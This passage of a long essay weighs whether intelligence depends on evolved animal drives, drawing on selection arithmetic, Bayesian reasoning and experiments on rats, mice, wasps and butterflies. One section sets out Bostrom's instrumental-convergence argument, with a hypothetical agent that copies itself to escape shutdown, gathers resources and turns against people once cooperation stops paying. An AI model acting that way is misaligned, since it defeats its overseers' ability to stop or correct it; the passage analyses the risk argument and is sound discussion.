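| Reduction in reproduction | Generations for the odds to halve | Generations to fall from 50% to 1% |
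|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,593 |
| 1% | 69 | 457 |
| 5% | 14 | 90 |

The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much an unused planning ability reduces reproduction. As a rough guide to scale, 5% of a human brain's tissue uses about 1% of the body's resting energy, though how much that reduces reproduction depends on how scarce food is. The calculation also leaves out chance, which in a small population can preserve a slightly harmful trait for a long time or even spread it. Even a harmless unused capacity would not last indefinitely, because mutations would gradually damage the genes behind it and selection would not remove those mutations.

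The last row of the table matters most for motives, because an intelligent animal with the wrong goals would probably do worse than one that didn't use its intelligence. Imagine a bird that uses its planning to arrange pebbles in spirals. Growing and running the extra brain tissue means it raises 1% fewer young, and it loses perhaps another 4% because it arranges pebbles when it could be feeding them. Birds like this would fall from half the population to 1% in about 90 generations. A bird that used the same ability to find food, and so raised 2% more young before the 1% loss, would have a small net advantage, and the ratio of such birds to the rest would double about every 71 generations. After a few thousand generations, the only birds that could plan would be those that mostly used planning to find food and do other things that helped them breed.

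Researchers have observed something like the first part of this in parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects. *What are the costs of learning?* describes lines of wasps that experimenters had selected for fast learning. The fast learners lived as long as ordinary wasps and showed no disadvantage in body fat, leg length or egg production. But when the experimenters stopped selecting, learning ability gradually returned to its original level, declining more than in lines where they had only weakened selection. The paper infers that fast learning slightly reduced fitness in a way the other measurements missed. This evidence is indirect, because no one observed which wasps left fewer offspring, but the argument predicts such a decline when an ability's benefits no longer outweigh its disadvantages.

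The sea squirt, which Bostrom mentions, makes a similar saving within its own lifetime. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

Under this mechanism, intelligence has to increase fitness only on average, and only in the environments where it evolved. A jay can sometimes hide a stone, and people can spend their evenings playing chess, as long as the same abilities helped their ancestors survive and reproduce enough in other ways. If the contingency reading is right, evolved intelligence should therefore mostly serve ends that used to promote fitness, though it may also have some uses that never did.

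### What cognition is for

Useless cognition disappears because it burdens an animal without helping it, so a full explanation must also say how useful cognition helps. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a general answer, the environmental complexity thesis, in the first chapter of a 1996 book. The chapter's online edition, *Naturalism and teleology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012), states that the function of cognition is "to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". "Function" here means the effect that explains why a trait is there, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts.

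Complexity in this sense is variety that makes a difference to what an animal should do. Suppose a bird eats berries, and either the red or the blue ones are poisonous. If red berries are always the safe ones, an inherited taste for red works as well as learning and needs less brain. If the safe colour changes from year to year, a bird that learns from its first few berries will do better for the rest of the season. If the safe colour changed every hour, what the bird learned would be out of date before the bird could use it. *Nematode mind* likewise states that selection favours learning when the environment varies within a generation but remains fairly predictable.

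Cognition also depends on regularities in the environment. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths contrast the environmental complexity view with signal detection theory, which emphasises the biases that let animals exploit regularities. A small bird that flees from every shadow overhead will usually be wrong, but it loses only a few seconds of feeding with each false alarm, whereas one missed hawk would kill it. A strong inherited bias can therefore work better than an even-handed assessment.

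This suggests a division of labour between drives and intelligence. Animals always need to eat and avoid predators, so evolution could build in hunger and fear. The location of food and the safe routes to it change too often to build in, so animals benefit from learning and planning. On the contingency reading, animals have both drives and intelligence because their needs are stable but the ways of meeting them change.

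Animals partly create the environments they have to deal with. Godfrey-Smith's thesis explains something inside an organism by something outside it, and Bedau's commentary, *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments* (1996), considers how far the outside is independent of the organism. A scrub jay has to remember where the larvae it has stored are, and how old they are, only because it hides food. Other animals are also part of the environment, and for a social primate they may be the most complicated part. The thesis can accommodate both cases, but doing so makes it harder to predict which environments should produce intelligence.

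A review in Times Higher Education notes that the thesis does not depend on any particular theory of how the cognitive machinery works. This makes it compatible with many theories of mind but limits what it can contribute here. A trait can have uses other than the one it was selected for. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm, but people can also stuff pillows with them. Similarly, whether planning machinery could pursue a goal such as making paperclips depends on how the machinery works, which an account of why animals have it does not explain.

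### Whether intelligence without animal ends is possible

The main objection to the contingency reading is that selection does not show that an intelligence independent of biological needs is possible. Selection would explain why no animal has one even if it were possible, but no animal would have one if it were impossible either. For example, no animal has titanium bones, which are physically possible but which evolution had no good way to produce. No animal lives without using energy either, because that is impossible. A naturalist who knew only that both were absent could not tell which one was possible.

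The calculation about the birds also assumes that planning can exist without the usual ends. It starts with a population in which half the birds have a planning ability that is idle or serves ends useless for fitness, and works out how fast those birds would disappear. If planning requires the usual ends, such birds could never have existed. The breeding experiments do not test this assumption, because the flies, wasps and guppies that learned better still had the usual drives. The experiments show that cognition has drawbacks and can decline when it brings no benefit.

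The argument that natural selection kept only minds that served fitness still helps the contingency reading. It is enough to explain why no animal has intelligence that isn't tied to particular ends, so that absence is no longer evidence that thinking needs such ends. But the contingency reading still needs separate support for the claim that such intelligence is possible. Bostrom argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal. He also replies to the traditional objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe certain things about what is good, and that those beliefs would move it to act. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate without some desire. If he was right, learning more would not by itself give an agent new final goals.

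Bostrom's argument does not require Hume to be right about motivation. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommended, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs that motivate. It might even be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. These possibilities show that the idea of an intelligent agent without the ends animals have is not obviously incoherent. Studying what helps or harms animals' fitness can't settle whether anyone can build such an agent.

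### Why Bostrom and LeCun disagree about risk

Bostrom and LeCun both believe that animals value survival because of how they evolved, and that an artificial mind need not share that value. LeCun and Zador conclude that an accidental AI takeover is unlikely, while Bostrom concludes that a superintelligent system with a harmless-sounding goal could be extremely dangerous. They disagree about instrumental convergence, particularly whether an agent needs anything like a survival instinct to protect itself.

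Suppose an agent wants only to calculate digits of pi and has a year of computing time, at a billion digits a day. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it begins. If it simply starts calculating, it can expect 0.9 × 365, or 328.5 billion digits. If it spends the first day copying itself to a machine that nobody will switch off, it is certain to get 364 billion. The agent makes the copy because that yields more digits, even though it has no fear of being switched off. Copying yields more whenever the chance of being switched off is above 1 in 365, or about 0.27%.

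Bostrom extends this reasoning to computing power, materials and the removal of threats. More resources would usually mean more digits, and people might interfere with the agent or block its access to materials it could use. It could cooperate with them while that produced more digits and turn against them when it no longer did. The agent in this argument has no ambition, so the argument doesn't depend on where ambition in animals comes from. Showing that dominance in primates comes from testosterone therefore rules out one path to a dangerous machine, but not this one.

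LeCun and Zador's article does not address the argument. They hold that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", and cite Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, as if being able to choose a machine's goals would keep it under control. That would follow if designers could reliably specify a goal that gave the machine no reason to resist them. Pinker comes closer to answering. He compares AI with table saws and cars, to which engineers added safeguards over time, and he expects people to have time to correct a system that pursues one goal at the expense of others. In 2015 he supported this by saying that progress in AI was slow, which is no longer true. The rest of his reply, that developers can test systems and fix them in stages, depends on whether testing reveals the faults.

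Bostrom accepts that this reasoning does not hold in every case. An agent whose task ends this afternoon has little reason to care about tomorrow, and one that expects its designers to run an equally good replacement with the same goal may have no reason to prefer itself. The result in the example also reverses if making the copy takes 60 days instead of one. The agent could then expect only 305 billion digits from making the copy, and would do better to start calculating and accept the 10% risk.

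## What the animal record can prove, and which observations would decide

The constraint and contingency readings both predict that intelligent animals will have drives, so finding drives in crows, rats and octopuses does little to decide between them. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, an observation changes the relative odds of two hypotheses only to the extent that it is more probable under one than the other.

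### What both readings predict

The theorem compares how probable the evidence would be on each reading. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A if B is true:

new odds on constraint = old odds × P(evidence | constraint) / P(evidence | contingency)

Suppose someone starts out thinking that the two readings are equally likely. Every intelligent animal studied so far has drives. The probability of that evidence is 1 under constraint and slightly less under contingency, say 0.99, because selection might have left an exception somewhere. The ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so belief in constraint rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%.

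The 0.99 is an assumption, but the result does not depend much on it. A probability of 0.9 would raise belief in constraint to only 53%. Belief would reach two thirds only if the probability were 0.5, meaning that selection would be as likely as not to leave an exception. That seems too low, given how quickly selection can remove a capacity whose benefits don't outweigh its drawbacks.

Different species are not independent pieces of evidence, because most of the doubt is about natural selection in general. Selection either reliably removes minds that don't serve fitness in both jays and apes, or is less strict in both. If each species instead had its own separate 1% chance of being an exception, the probability of finding no exceptions among 100 species would be 0.99^100, or about 0.37, on the contingency reading, and belief in constraint would rise to about 73%.

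Suppose that, if contingency is true, there is a 99% chance that selection is strict and gives every intelligent species drives, and a 1% chance that it is lax and gives each species drives only half the time. The probability that one species has drives is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.995. The probability that 100 species all have them is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5^100, or almost exactly 0.99. If constraint guarantees drives and starts with a probability of 50%, its probability rises to 50.1% after one species and levels off at about 50.3%, however many more species biologists examine.

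*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives a more everyday example. Someone catches 100 fish in a pond, all more than six inches long. This would be good evidence that the pond has no fish much smaller than that, unless the net cannot catch small fish. With such a net, we would expect 100 large fish whether or not the pond had small ones, and catching another 100 would add no evidence. According to Kotzen's *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, most philosophers accept that we should consider how someone gathered the evidence, but they disagree about how to do it.

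Natural selection has filtered the animal minds we can observe. A lineage that selection removed no longer exists, so searching more carefully among animals would not find it. To learn what other minds are possible, we would need minds that selection had not filtered, or experiments that change the minds it left.

### Separate origins of intelligence

Defenders of the constraint reading can reply that intelligence evolved more than once. The ancestors of octopuses separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and crows and apes also evolved intelligence independently. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar features convergence, and they often treat it as a repeated experiment. If intelligence and motive occur together in all three groups, the link is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one of them.

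Separate origins do solve one problem, which is that related species inherit features together. Every mammal makes milk, but if milk evolved once, thousands of mammal species amount to one case. In *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) simulated two traits that had no effect on each other in two large groups of species, then added a single abrupt change in both traits near the origin of one group. A standard method of correcting for shared ancestry often still produced a statistically significant relationship between the traits, and larger changes made this more likely. Likewise, 100 species of monkeys and apes that inherited both intelligence and hunger from one ancestor would be a single case of the two occurring together.

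Crows, apes and octopuses evolved intelligence independently, but their common ancestor may already have had simple emotional states, since these occur throughout the vertebrates and invertebrates. In that case, intelligence evolved three times in animals that already had drives, and the two did not arise together in any of them.

The larger difficulty is that convergence has several possible causes, which Losos (2011) reviews in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*. Sharks, tunas, ichthyosaurs and dolphins are all streamlined because natural selection favoured that shape in fast swimmers. Many salamanders have independently gone from five toes to four because of how their limbs grow. The number of toes depends partly on the number of cells in the limb bud, so a species that evolves a smaller body or larger cells may lose a toe whether or not four toes are better. Chance can also make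 unrelated species more alike.

A trait can become common in one environment because selection favoured something else. If a salamander lineage becomes smaller by keeping its juvenile form into adulthood, it may keep other juvenile features, such as webbed feet. Webbed feet might then evolve repeatedly in the same habitat without being useful there. Losos therefore treats convergence as a reason to propose an explanation, which biologists must then test by measuring selection, studying what the trait does, or breeding animals.

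Drives and intelligence could occur together in crows, apes and octopuses for any of these reasons. All three had to find food, avoid predators and reproduce, so selection would have given them similar ends even if thinking did not require those ends. The streamlined swimmers are evidence of what fast swimming favours, but they can't tell us what shape a body would have if it never had to swim. Similarly, although intelligence evolved separately in these three groups, selection shaped all of them, so they can't tell us what a mind would be like if selection had not built it. They do make it unlikely that the link depends on a special feature of the mammalian brain.

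### Animals that do not try

Behavioural tests also filter the evidence, because an animal shows its intelligence only when it wants something enough to use it. If a jay will not hide food, a food-hiding test cannot measure its memory.

van Horik and Madden (2016), in *A problem with problem solving*, measured how much this matters. They gave 200 young pheasants puzzles with a live mealworm inside a transparent container, and left another worm in the open beside each puzzle. The time a bird took to reach the free worm indicated how keen it was, and the number of times it pecked at the container indicated how persistent it was. Birds that approached faster and pecked more were more likely to get the second worm.

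The successful birds did not seem to be better learners. Those that solved a puzzle on two consecutive days were not significantly faster the second time and did not need significantly fewer pecks. One puzzle was a dish whose lid came off if the bird pulled a wire loop or a matchstick. Of the 20 pheasants that opened it on both days, nine changed their method. The birds had only two attempts at each puzzle, of two minutes each, so the experiment could have missed slower learning. Even so, ranking these pheasants by success would mostly have meant ranking them by how much they wanted the worm and how long they kept trying.

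Removing the reward worm had opposite effects on two of the puzzles. Of the birds that took the free worm, 43% tipped over a cup with another worm inside, but only 2 of 20 tipped over an empty one. For the dish, 46% succeeded with a worm inside and 12 of 17 (71%) without one. When the birds could see a worm in the dish, most pecked at the clear lid above it, which did not help. When the dish was empty, they concentrated on the loop and the matchstick. van Horik and Madden suggest that these birds were exploring. If so, they were still motivated, but by curiosity, which suited this puzzle better than appetite did.

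Motivation does not explain every difference between animals. In *How to solve novel problems*, wild great tits had to solve a problem to reach their nestlings. The time they spent trying did not determine which birds succeeded, and those that did spent less time on the nest box than those that failed. But failure is often hard to interpret. *Grow up, be persistent, and stay focused* reports that 60% of the free-ranging possums that failed their first attempt at a food puzzle were looking out for danger in the last second of that attempt. They may have been able to solve the puzzle but cared more about getting away.

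All these animals wanted something. An animal that could predict and plan superbly but wanted nothing would ignore the worm, the nestlings and the puzzle, and would score zero, the same as an animal that could not plan at all. An animal with unusual goals would have a similar problem. The bird imagined earlier, which used its planning to arrange pebbles, would do badly on a test that rewarded success with worms, and nobody would discover its ability unless they thought to offer pebbles. So even if selection had left a few such animals alive, researchers might well have recorded them as unintelligent.

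### Why some combinations are missing

Biologists face the same kind of problem with bodies. *Developmental Constraints*, part of a developmental biology textbook, points out that there are only about three dozen animal phyla, the groups that correspond to the major body plans, although other plans are easy to imagine. The missing plans might be bad for survival, or animals might have no way to grow them.

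In *Two Concepts of Constraint*, Amundson discusses a thought experiment by the biologist Pere Alberch that would separate these explanations. Alberch imagined plotting every known form as a point on a graph, where the points fall into clusters with gaps between them. He then imagined breeding the animals in one cluster for many generations with as little selection as possible. They would mate at random without competing, and chemicals or radiation would cause more mutations. The descendants would spread into the gaps if selection had emptied them, but most of the gaps would remain if the animals could not develop the missing forms. On a graph of intelligence against drives, the relevant gap would be where intelligent animals without the usual drives would appear.

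Removing selection can show whether it, rather than constraint, explains a simple trait. Losos describes how John Endler moved guppies from pools with predators to pools upstream without them, and their descendants quickly became more colourful. Selection had kept the guppies drab, not an inability to make bright colours. Removing selection on drives would be much harder. Losos notes that constraint and selection become difficult to distinguish when a new form begins to develop but the embryo dies. Similarly, an animal born without hunger would starve before anyone could test its intelligence, unless somebody fed it.

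Biologists also disagree about what would count as a constraint. According to Amundson, those who study adaptation tend to look for constraints where an animal falls short of the best design. They would miss a constraint that links intelligence with drives, because an animal that can plan is better off if it also gets hungry. Developmental biologists look instead at which forms can arise, useful or not. Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, adds that this kind of constraint can make some variants rarer or prevent them entirely. Development determines which variants appear and selection then acts on them, so both could have helped to link intelligence with drives.

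Even if Alberch's experiment left the corner empty, it would show only what animals can become, because it would have started with animals. John Maynard Smith and colleagues' 1985 review *Developmental constraints and evolution* distinguishes universal constraints from local ones. A universal constraint applies to everything, usually because it follows from physical law. For example, lengthening a lever's output arm makes the end move faster but reduces the force it can exert, whether the lever is a crane or a jaw. A local constraint applies only to some groups. Birds, bats and pterosaurs all evolved wings from their forelimbs, and Losos observes that no vertebrate has both forelimbs and wings. Most insects have wings as well as six legs, so flight itself does not require giving up forelimbs.

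### Butterflies with matching eyespots

The eyespots of the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* show that a correlation can be misleading. Each eyespot has a white centre surrounded by a black ring and then a gold ring. A butterfly with one large eyespot tends to have other large ones, and a butterfly with one unusually gold eyespot tends to have other unusually gold ones. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compared attempts to break these two links by selective breeding.

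Before the breeding began, two eyespots appeared to be linked about as strongly in size as in colour. The correlation between them was 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour, and the estimated genetic correlations were 0.58 and 0.68. For ten generations, the experimenters bred from the females with the most extreme combinations. In some lines they selected for change in the same direction, for example to make both eyespots larger, and both traits changed quickly. In other lines they selected for change in opposite directions.

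Selection easily changed the sizes of the two eyespots independently. The lines soon included butterflies with one large and one small eyespot, in combinations not seen in the starting population, and they changed about as fast as the lines in which both eyespots grew or shrank together. Ten generations of selection for one blacker and one more gold eyespot produced no new colour combinations, and the response was on average about a sixth as large as when both eyespots were selected to become blacker or both more gold.

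The explanation probably lies in how the wing develops. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a signal that weakens as it spreads outwards. Each centre controls its own signal, so one eyespot can grow without the others. The colours depend on how strong the signal must be before the surrounding cells make black or gold pigment. These thresholds seem to be the same across the wing, so a change that makes one eyespot more gold affects the others. Allen and colleagues could not exclude other explanations. Past selection might have linked the two traits in different ways, or the laboratory butterflies might by chance have carried rare gene variants that let eyespot sizes change independently but none that did the same for colours.

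The colour link has exceptions, though without further study it might have looked universal. *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots* (Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues, 2020) tests for the link in 1,249 male butterflies from 288 species and subspecies in *Bicyclus* and related genera. In most of them, the colours of the two main forewing eyespots matched closely. But in *Heteropsis*, a genus from Madagascar, most species have a much wider yellow ring on the rear eyespot than on the front one.

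To find out what had changed, the researchers took signalling cells from the rear eyespot of one *Heteropsis* species and grafted them further forward on the developing wing in 473 pupae. The transplanted cells produced an eyespot with a narrow yellow ring, but the ring was wide where the signal spread back across a particular vein. The rear part of the wing had evolved its own response to the same signal. Ten generations of strong selection could not overcome the colour constraint in *Bicyclus*, but a related lineage had escaped it.

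Even if breeding never separated intelligence from drives in any animal, a system with a different design might still have one without the other. The constraint reading requires a link that holds for every design, so a link that holds only in animals, however strict, is compatible with the contingency reading. Such a link would matter mainly to someone who built an artificial mind by copying an animal's brain.

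### Observations that would decide

Evidence can decide between the readings only if it is much more probable under one than under the other. Suppose an experimenter tries to remove some of an animal's ends without harming its intelligence. Under the constraint reading, the chance that this appears to succeed might be 5%, to allow for measurement error. Under the contingency reading it might be only 60%, because the link could still be a local constraint in animal brains. Starting from even odds, success would reduce belief in constraint to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.60), or about 8%. Failure would raise it to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. These probabilities are illustrative, but if the real ones are similar, a single experiment would change belief far more than the whole record of animals that both think and want.

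The most direct experiment would replace one of an animal's goals. If the animal came to seek something it had always avoided, and planned just as skilfully to get it, its intelligence would not have depended on the old goal. This would count against the strong form of constraint, but only for that goal, because the animal would still have its other drives.

Removing all of an animal's wants would test the weak form, but it runs into the measurement problem, because an animal that wants nothing will not show what it knows. The experimenter would have to give the animal a chance to learn while it wanted nothing, then restore its wants and test what it had learned. If it had learned something, at least that kind of learning does not need a current motive. The weak form could still be true of planning, which needs a goal.

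A breeding experiment would test constraint best by producing a line of animals in which a drive such as fear almost disappeared over the generations while learning and planning remained as good as before. Breeding cleverer animals with unchanged drives would be less informative, because all three forms of constraint require certain ends to be present, but none requires them to become stronger as intelligence increases. If breeders failed to produce a line with almost no fear, the *Heteropsis* butterflies would be a reason not to conclude that such a line was impossible.

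Ends that reduce fitness can help decide between constraint and contingency only if they last. On either account, animals will keep pursuing an end for some time after a change in their environment has made it harmful. If thinking requires that end, selection cannot remove it without also removing the thinking, so it should persist in intelligent species even when it reduces reproduction for a very long time. Otherwise, as long as some animals inherit a weaker version of the end, selection should weaken it and leave the intelligence.

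A capable mind produced by some process other than natural selection would test the middle and strong forms most directly, because neither the shared filter nor any local constraint in animal brains would apply to it. But a system that protects itself might do so only as a means, as the paperclip maker would, so observers would need to find out whether it stopped protecting itself when doing so no longer served its other goals. A system that learned from human writing might also have picked up human ends, which would make it less independent of natural selection than one would expect from its hardware.

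| Observation | Constraint predicts | Contingency predicts | Form of constraint it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends replaced, with cognition intact | Planning deteriorates when a required end is gone | Planning can stay as good and serve the new end | Strong |
| Wanting removed, with learning intact | Learning stops when wanting does | Learning can continue | Weak, but only for learning |
| Breeding that moves one trait alone | A required drive cannot fade unless intelligence fades too | A drive can fade while intelligence remains, unless a local constraint links them | Middle or strong, depending on the drive |
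| Ends that persist against fitness | Required ends last as long as intelligence does, even at a heavy cost | Harmful ends last for a time, then weaken while intelligence remains | Middle or strong, depending on the end |
| Capable minds from another process, with unrelated ends | No such minds, because every capable mind has the required ends | Such minds can exist, with ends that depend on the process that built them | Middle and strong |

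## Experiments that change what an animal wants or remove its wanting

Researchers have run rough versions of some of the experiments that could separate constraint from contingency. They have made rats seek out a painful object and taught mice where to find food while the mice lacked the brain chemistry needed to look for it. But they designed these experiments to study addiction, appetite and infection, so they rarely checked whether an animal planned as well for a new goal as for its old ones.

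### Wanting, liking and learning

*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides an animal's response to a reward into liking, wanting and learning. Liking is the pleasure of getting the reward. Wanting is the pull towards the reward or a cue for it. Learning covers what the animal knows about predicting and finding the reward.

A hungry rat that knows where the sugar is will usually go there and enjoy it, so learning, wanting and liking occur together. Experimenters can tell them apart because they affect different behaviour. A rat that likes a taste sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, while a rat that finds it disgusting gapes. Wanting affects how eagerly a rat approaches something and how hard it works to get it. Learning may have no visible effect until the rat has a reason to use what it knows.

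Wanting in this sense differs from having a goal. A smoker who has decided to quit can still feel strongly drawn to a cigarette. So an experiment that changes what attracts an animal may not change what it plans for.

### Rats that returned to a shock

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used light to control neurons in the central amygdala of rats, a part of the brain that helps give importance to rewards and threats. They infected the neurons with a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that laser light delivered through an implanted optical fibre could make them fire. Control rats received a virus without that gene, and the laser did not make their neurons fire.

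In one experiment, rats could earn either sugar or cocaine by poking their noses into different holes. A laser came on with the sugar for five rats and with the cocaine for six. By the fourth day, the rats chose the reward that came with the laser 87% of the time, while control rats chose the two about equally often.

In another experiment, a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire stuck out from the cage wall, and the laser came on whenever a rat was within 2 cm of it. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Many of them kicked bedding over it, as rats do to a threat. The stimulated rats touched the rod and received a shock five times on average on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Most of them chewed it. They flinched at each shock as the control rats did, which suggests that the shocks still hurt.

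Warlow and colleagues then put a large opaque block between the rats and the rod. All five stimulated rats they tested climbed over it to touch the rod. Each time the experimenters put the rats back, the rats climbed over again, about five times on average in 15 minutes. In a different box with no rod, stimulated rats also poked a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod.

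The block is the most useful part of the experiment for comparing constraint and contingency. It stood in the rats' way and kept them from easily seeing the rod, so they had to remember where the rod was and climb over the block to reach it. They were using ordinary abilities to reach something they would normally have avoided. But climbing over a block is a simple way to reach a goal, and Warlow and colleagues did not compare how well the same rats solved problems for food.

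Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more animals. The laser activated all types of central amygdala neurons in 26 rats, and only those with the D1 dopamine receptor in another 19. Over the first three days, both groups took about 14 shocks per session, although the experimenters removed any rat that reached 20. Control rats took fewer than two. On the fourth day, with the laser off, the average fell to 3.0 in the first group and 2.1 in the second. With the laser on again the next day, the averages rose to 11.2 and 11.5.

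The rats may have wanted the rod but not the shocks. Warlow and colleagues saw them sniff closely at it, and sometimes briefly hold back a paw as if to avoid a shock, before they came too close and got one.

These results count against a version of the strong form in which an intelligent animal must always avoid what hurts it, but only for one object and mostly while the laser is on. The rats still had hunger, thirst and their other drives, so the results don't count against the rest of the strong form, or against the middle and weak forms.

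### Rats steered by remote control

In *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002) put electrodes in rats' brains and a small stimulator on each rat's back. Stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres, rewarded the rats, and stimulating the part of the cortex that handles touch gave them cues. According to Genome Biology (2002), an operator could train the rats from as far as 500 metres away and guide them through pipes and around mazes. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* reports that the rats also went through piles of collapsed concrete and into brightly lit open areas, which rats instinctively avoid.

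The rats worked for stimulation that brought them no food, safety or mates and met no other bodily need. But the operator chose the route and the rats only had to follow the cues, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an animal can plan for a new goal.

Older drives also limited what the operator could make the rats do. According to innovations-report, even continuous stimulation could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height. This result is consistent with all three forms of constraint, because the rats still protected themselves when the danger was great enough, and the reward gave them a final goal, as the weak form requires.

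### A repellent cue that became attractive overnight

Rats find very salty water disgusting unless their bodies are short of salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this fact to reverse the value of a cue without any new learning. When one metal lever slid into the cage, a tube delivered a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, signaled sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The 12 rats quickly learned to approach the sugar lever and retreat from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

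After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although salt had always tasted disgusting to them until then. Their interest in the other levers did not change. When their salt levels had recovered a few days later, much of the attraction to the salt lever disappeared.

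The model that Robinson and Berridge use to explain this adds the effect of the body's state to what the rat has learned. Leaving out rewards that come later, it is:

value of the cue now = learned value + log κ

Here κ represents the body's present state, and equals 1 when that state is the same as during training. Suppose the rat has learned to give the salt lever a value of −2. While the rat has enough salt, adding log κ leaves the value at −2, because log 1 is 0. If salt deficiency raises κ to 55, log κ is about 4 and the value becomes +2. Multiplying the learned value by κ would instead give −110, and the lever would become more repellent as the need for salt grew.

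This result bears on Heylighen's claim that a mind could not keep its knowledge separate from its values. The rats had learned that the lever came before an intense salty taste, and this knowledge could guide them away from the lever one day and towards it the next. Their values may still have determined what they learned, since an animal has good reason to notice whatever comes before a disgusting taste. But once they had the knowledge, it did not depend on their disliking the taste.

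It is less clear whether rats can also plan to satisfy the new appetite. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats short of salt pressed more on a lever they associated with salt. In other experiments they cite, rats did not perform actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it again and found it pleasant. They suggest that the results differ because of the presence of a distinctive cue, such as the lever. If so, a rat can become attracted to something without making it a goal that guides everything it does.

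The salt appetite experiments don't rule out any of the three forms of constraint, because salt appetite is itself an evolved drive that helps keep the animal alive. Robinson and Berridge mention a report that Kenyan elephants that have chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to find salt. Natural selection would favour an animal that could use old knowledge for a need it had never felt before.

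### A parasite that reduces fear

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that infects many warm-blooded animals but reproduces sexually only in cats. Vyas, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific*, found that infected rats and mice were attracted to the smell of cats, which uninfected ones avoid. The infection did not seem to reduce general anxiety, learned fear, the sense of smell or learning that involved no threat. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways*, looked for the cause and found that, in infected rats, cat odour increased activity in brain areas involved in sexual attraction.

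If this is right, the infection reversed one goal and left learning intact, which is close to what the contingency reading predicts. But researchers disagree about how specific the change is. Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, also found that infected mice were attracted to bobcat urine when it was the only odour available. They then let mice choose between four compartments, which smelled of bobcat, fox, guinea pig or the mouse itself. Uninfected mice spent most of their time near their own smell. Infected mice left it more readily and spent longer near the fox and guinea pig odours, but were not especially attracted to the bobcat odour.

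The infected mice were less cautious in other ways too. They spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, quickly approached an experimenter's hand, and were more willing to enter a compartment with an anaesthetised rat, a predator of mice. They were as interested in objects as in another mouse, whereas uninfected mice preferred the other mouse. The changes were larger in mice with more parasite cysts in their brains and stronger signs of inflammation. Boillat and colleagues therefore think that inflammation makes the mice less cautious in general, and that the parasite does not specifically remove their fear of cats.

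This is a good objection to the idea that the parasite targets one fear, but it does not necessarily support the constraint reading. If Boillat and colleagues are right, infected mice lost more of the ends that the strong form treats as necessary, including much of their caution and their preference for company. But they could still remember what they had seen. After getting used to two identical objects, they spent longer with a new object than with a familiar one, as uninfected mice did.

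Recognising an object is a modest ability, though, and Boillat and colleagues note that other studies have found changes in infected rodents' learning and memory. They also found that infection substantially changed the activity of 1,663 genes in the brain, so it is hard to treat the infection as a change in ends alone. The result still suggests that at least some memory does not require normal fear of predators, which counts against the strong form on that point. It doesn't contradict the middle form, because less fearful mice still eat and drink, or the weak form, because they still have goals.

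### Learning without the matching motive

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats could learn a maze without a reward. They put hungry rats through the maze once a day. Some rats found food at the end every day, while others found none until the eleventh day. Until then, the unrewarded rats made many more wrong turns. The day after they first found food, they made about as few wrong turns as the rats fed every day. They had evidently learned much of the layout earlier, but without food at the end they had no reason to take the shortest route.

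These rats had motives even though they received no reward. They were hungry throughout, and may have been curious or looking for a way out. The experiment shows that an animal can learn something before the knowledge is useful for any goal the animal is pursuing. This is consistent with all three forms of constraint, since none of them requires that all learning be rewarded.

A harder test uses mice that cannot make dopamine because researchers deleted the gene for an enzyme needed to produce it. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that these mice seem normal at birth but then eat less, become inactive and die at about three weeks. L-dopa, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, keeps them alive. Raising dopamine in the striatum, a part of the brain, to a tenth of the usual level is enough for them to eat normally.

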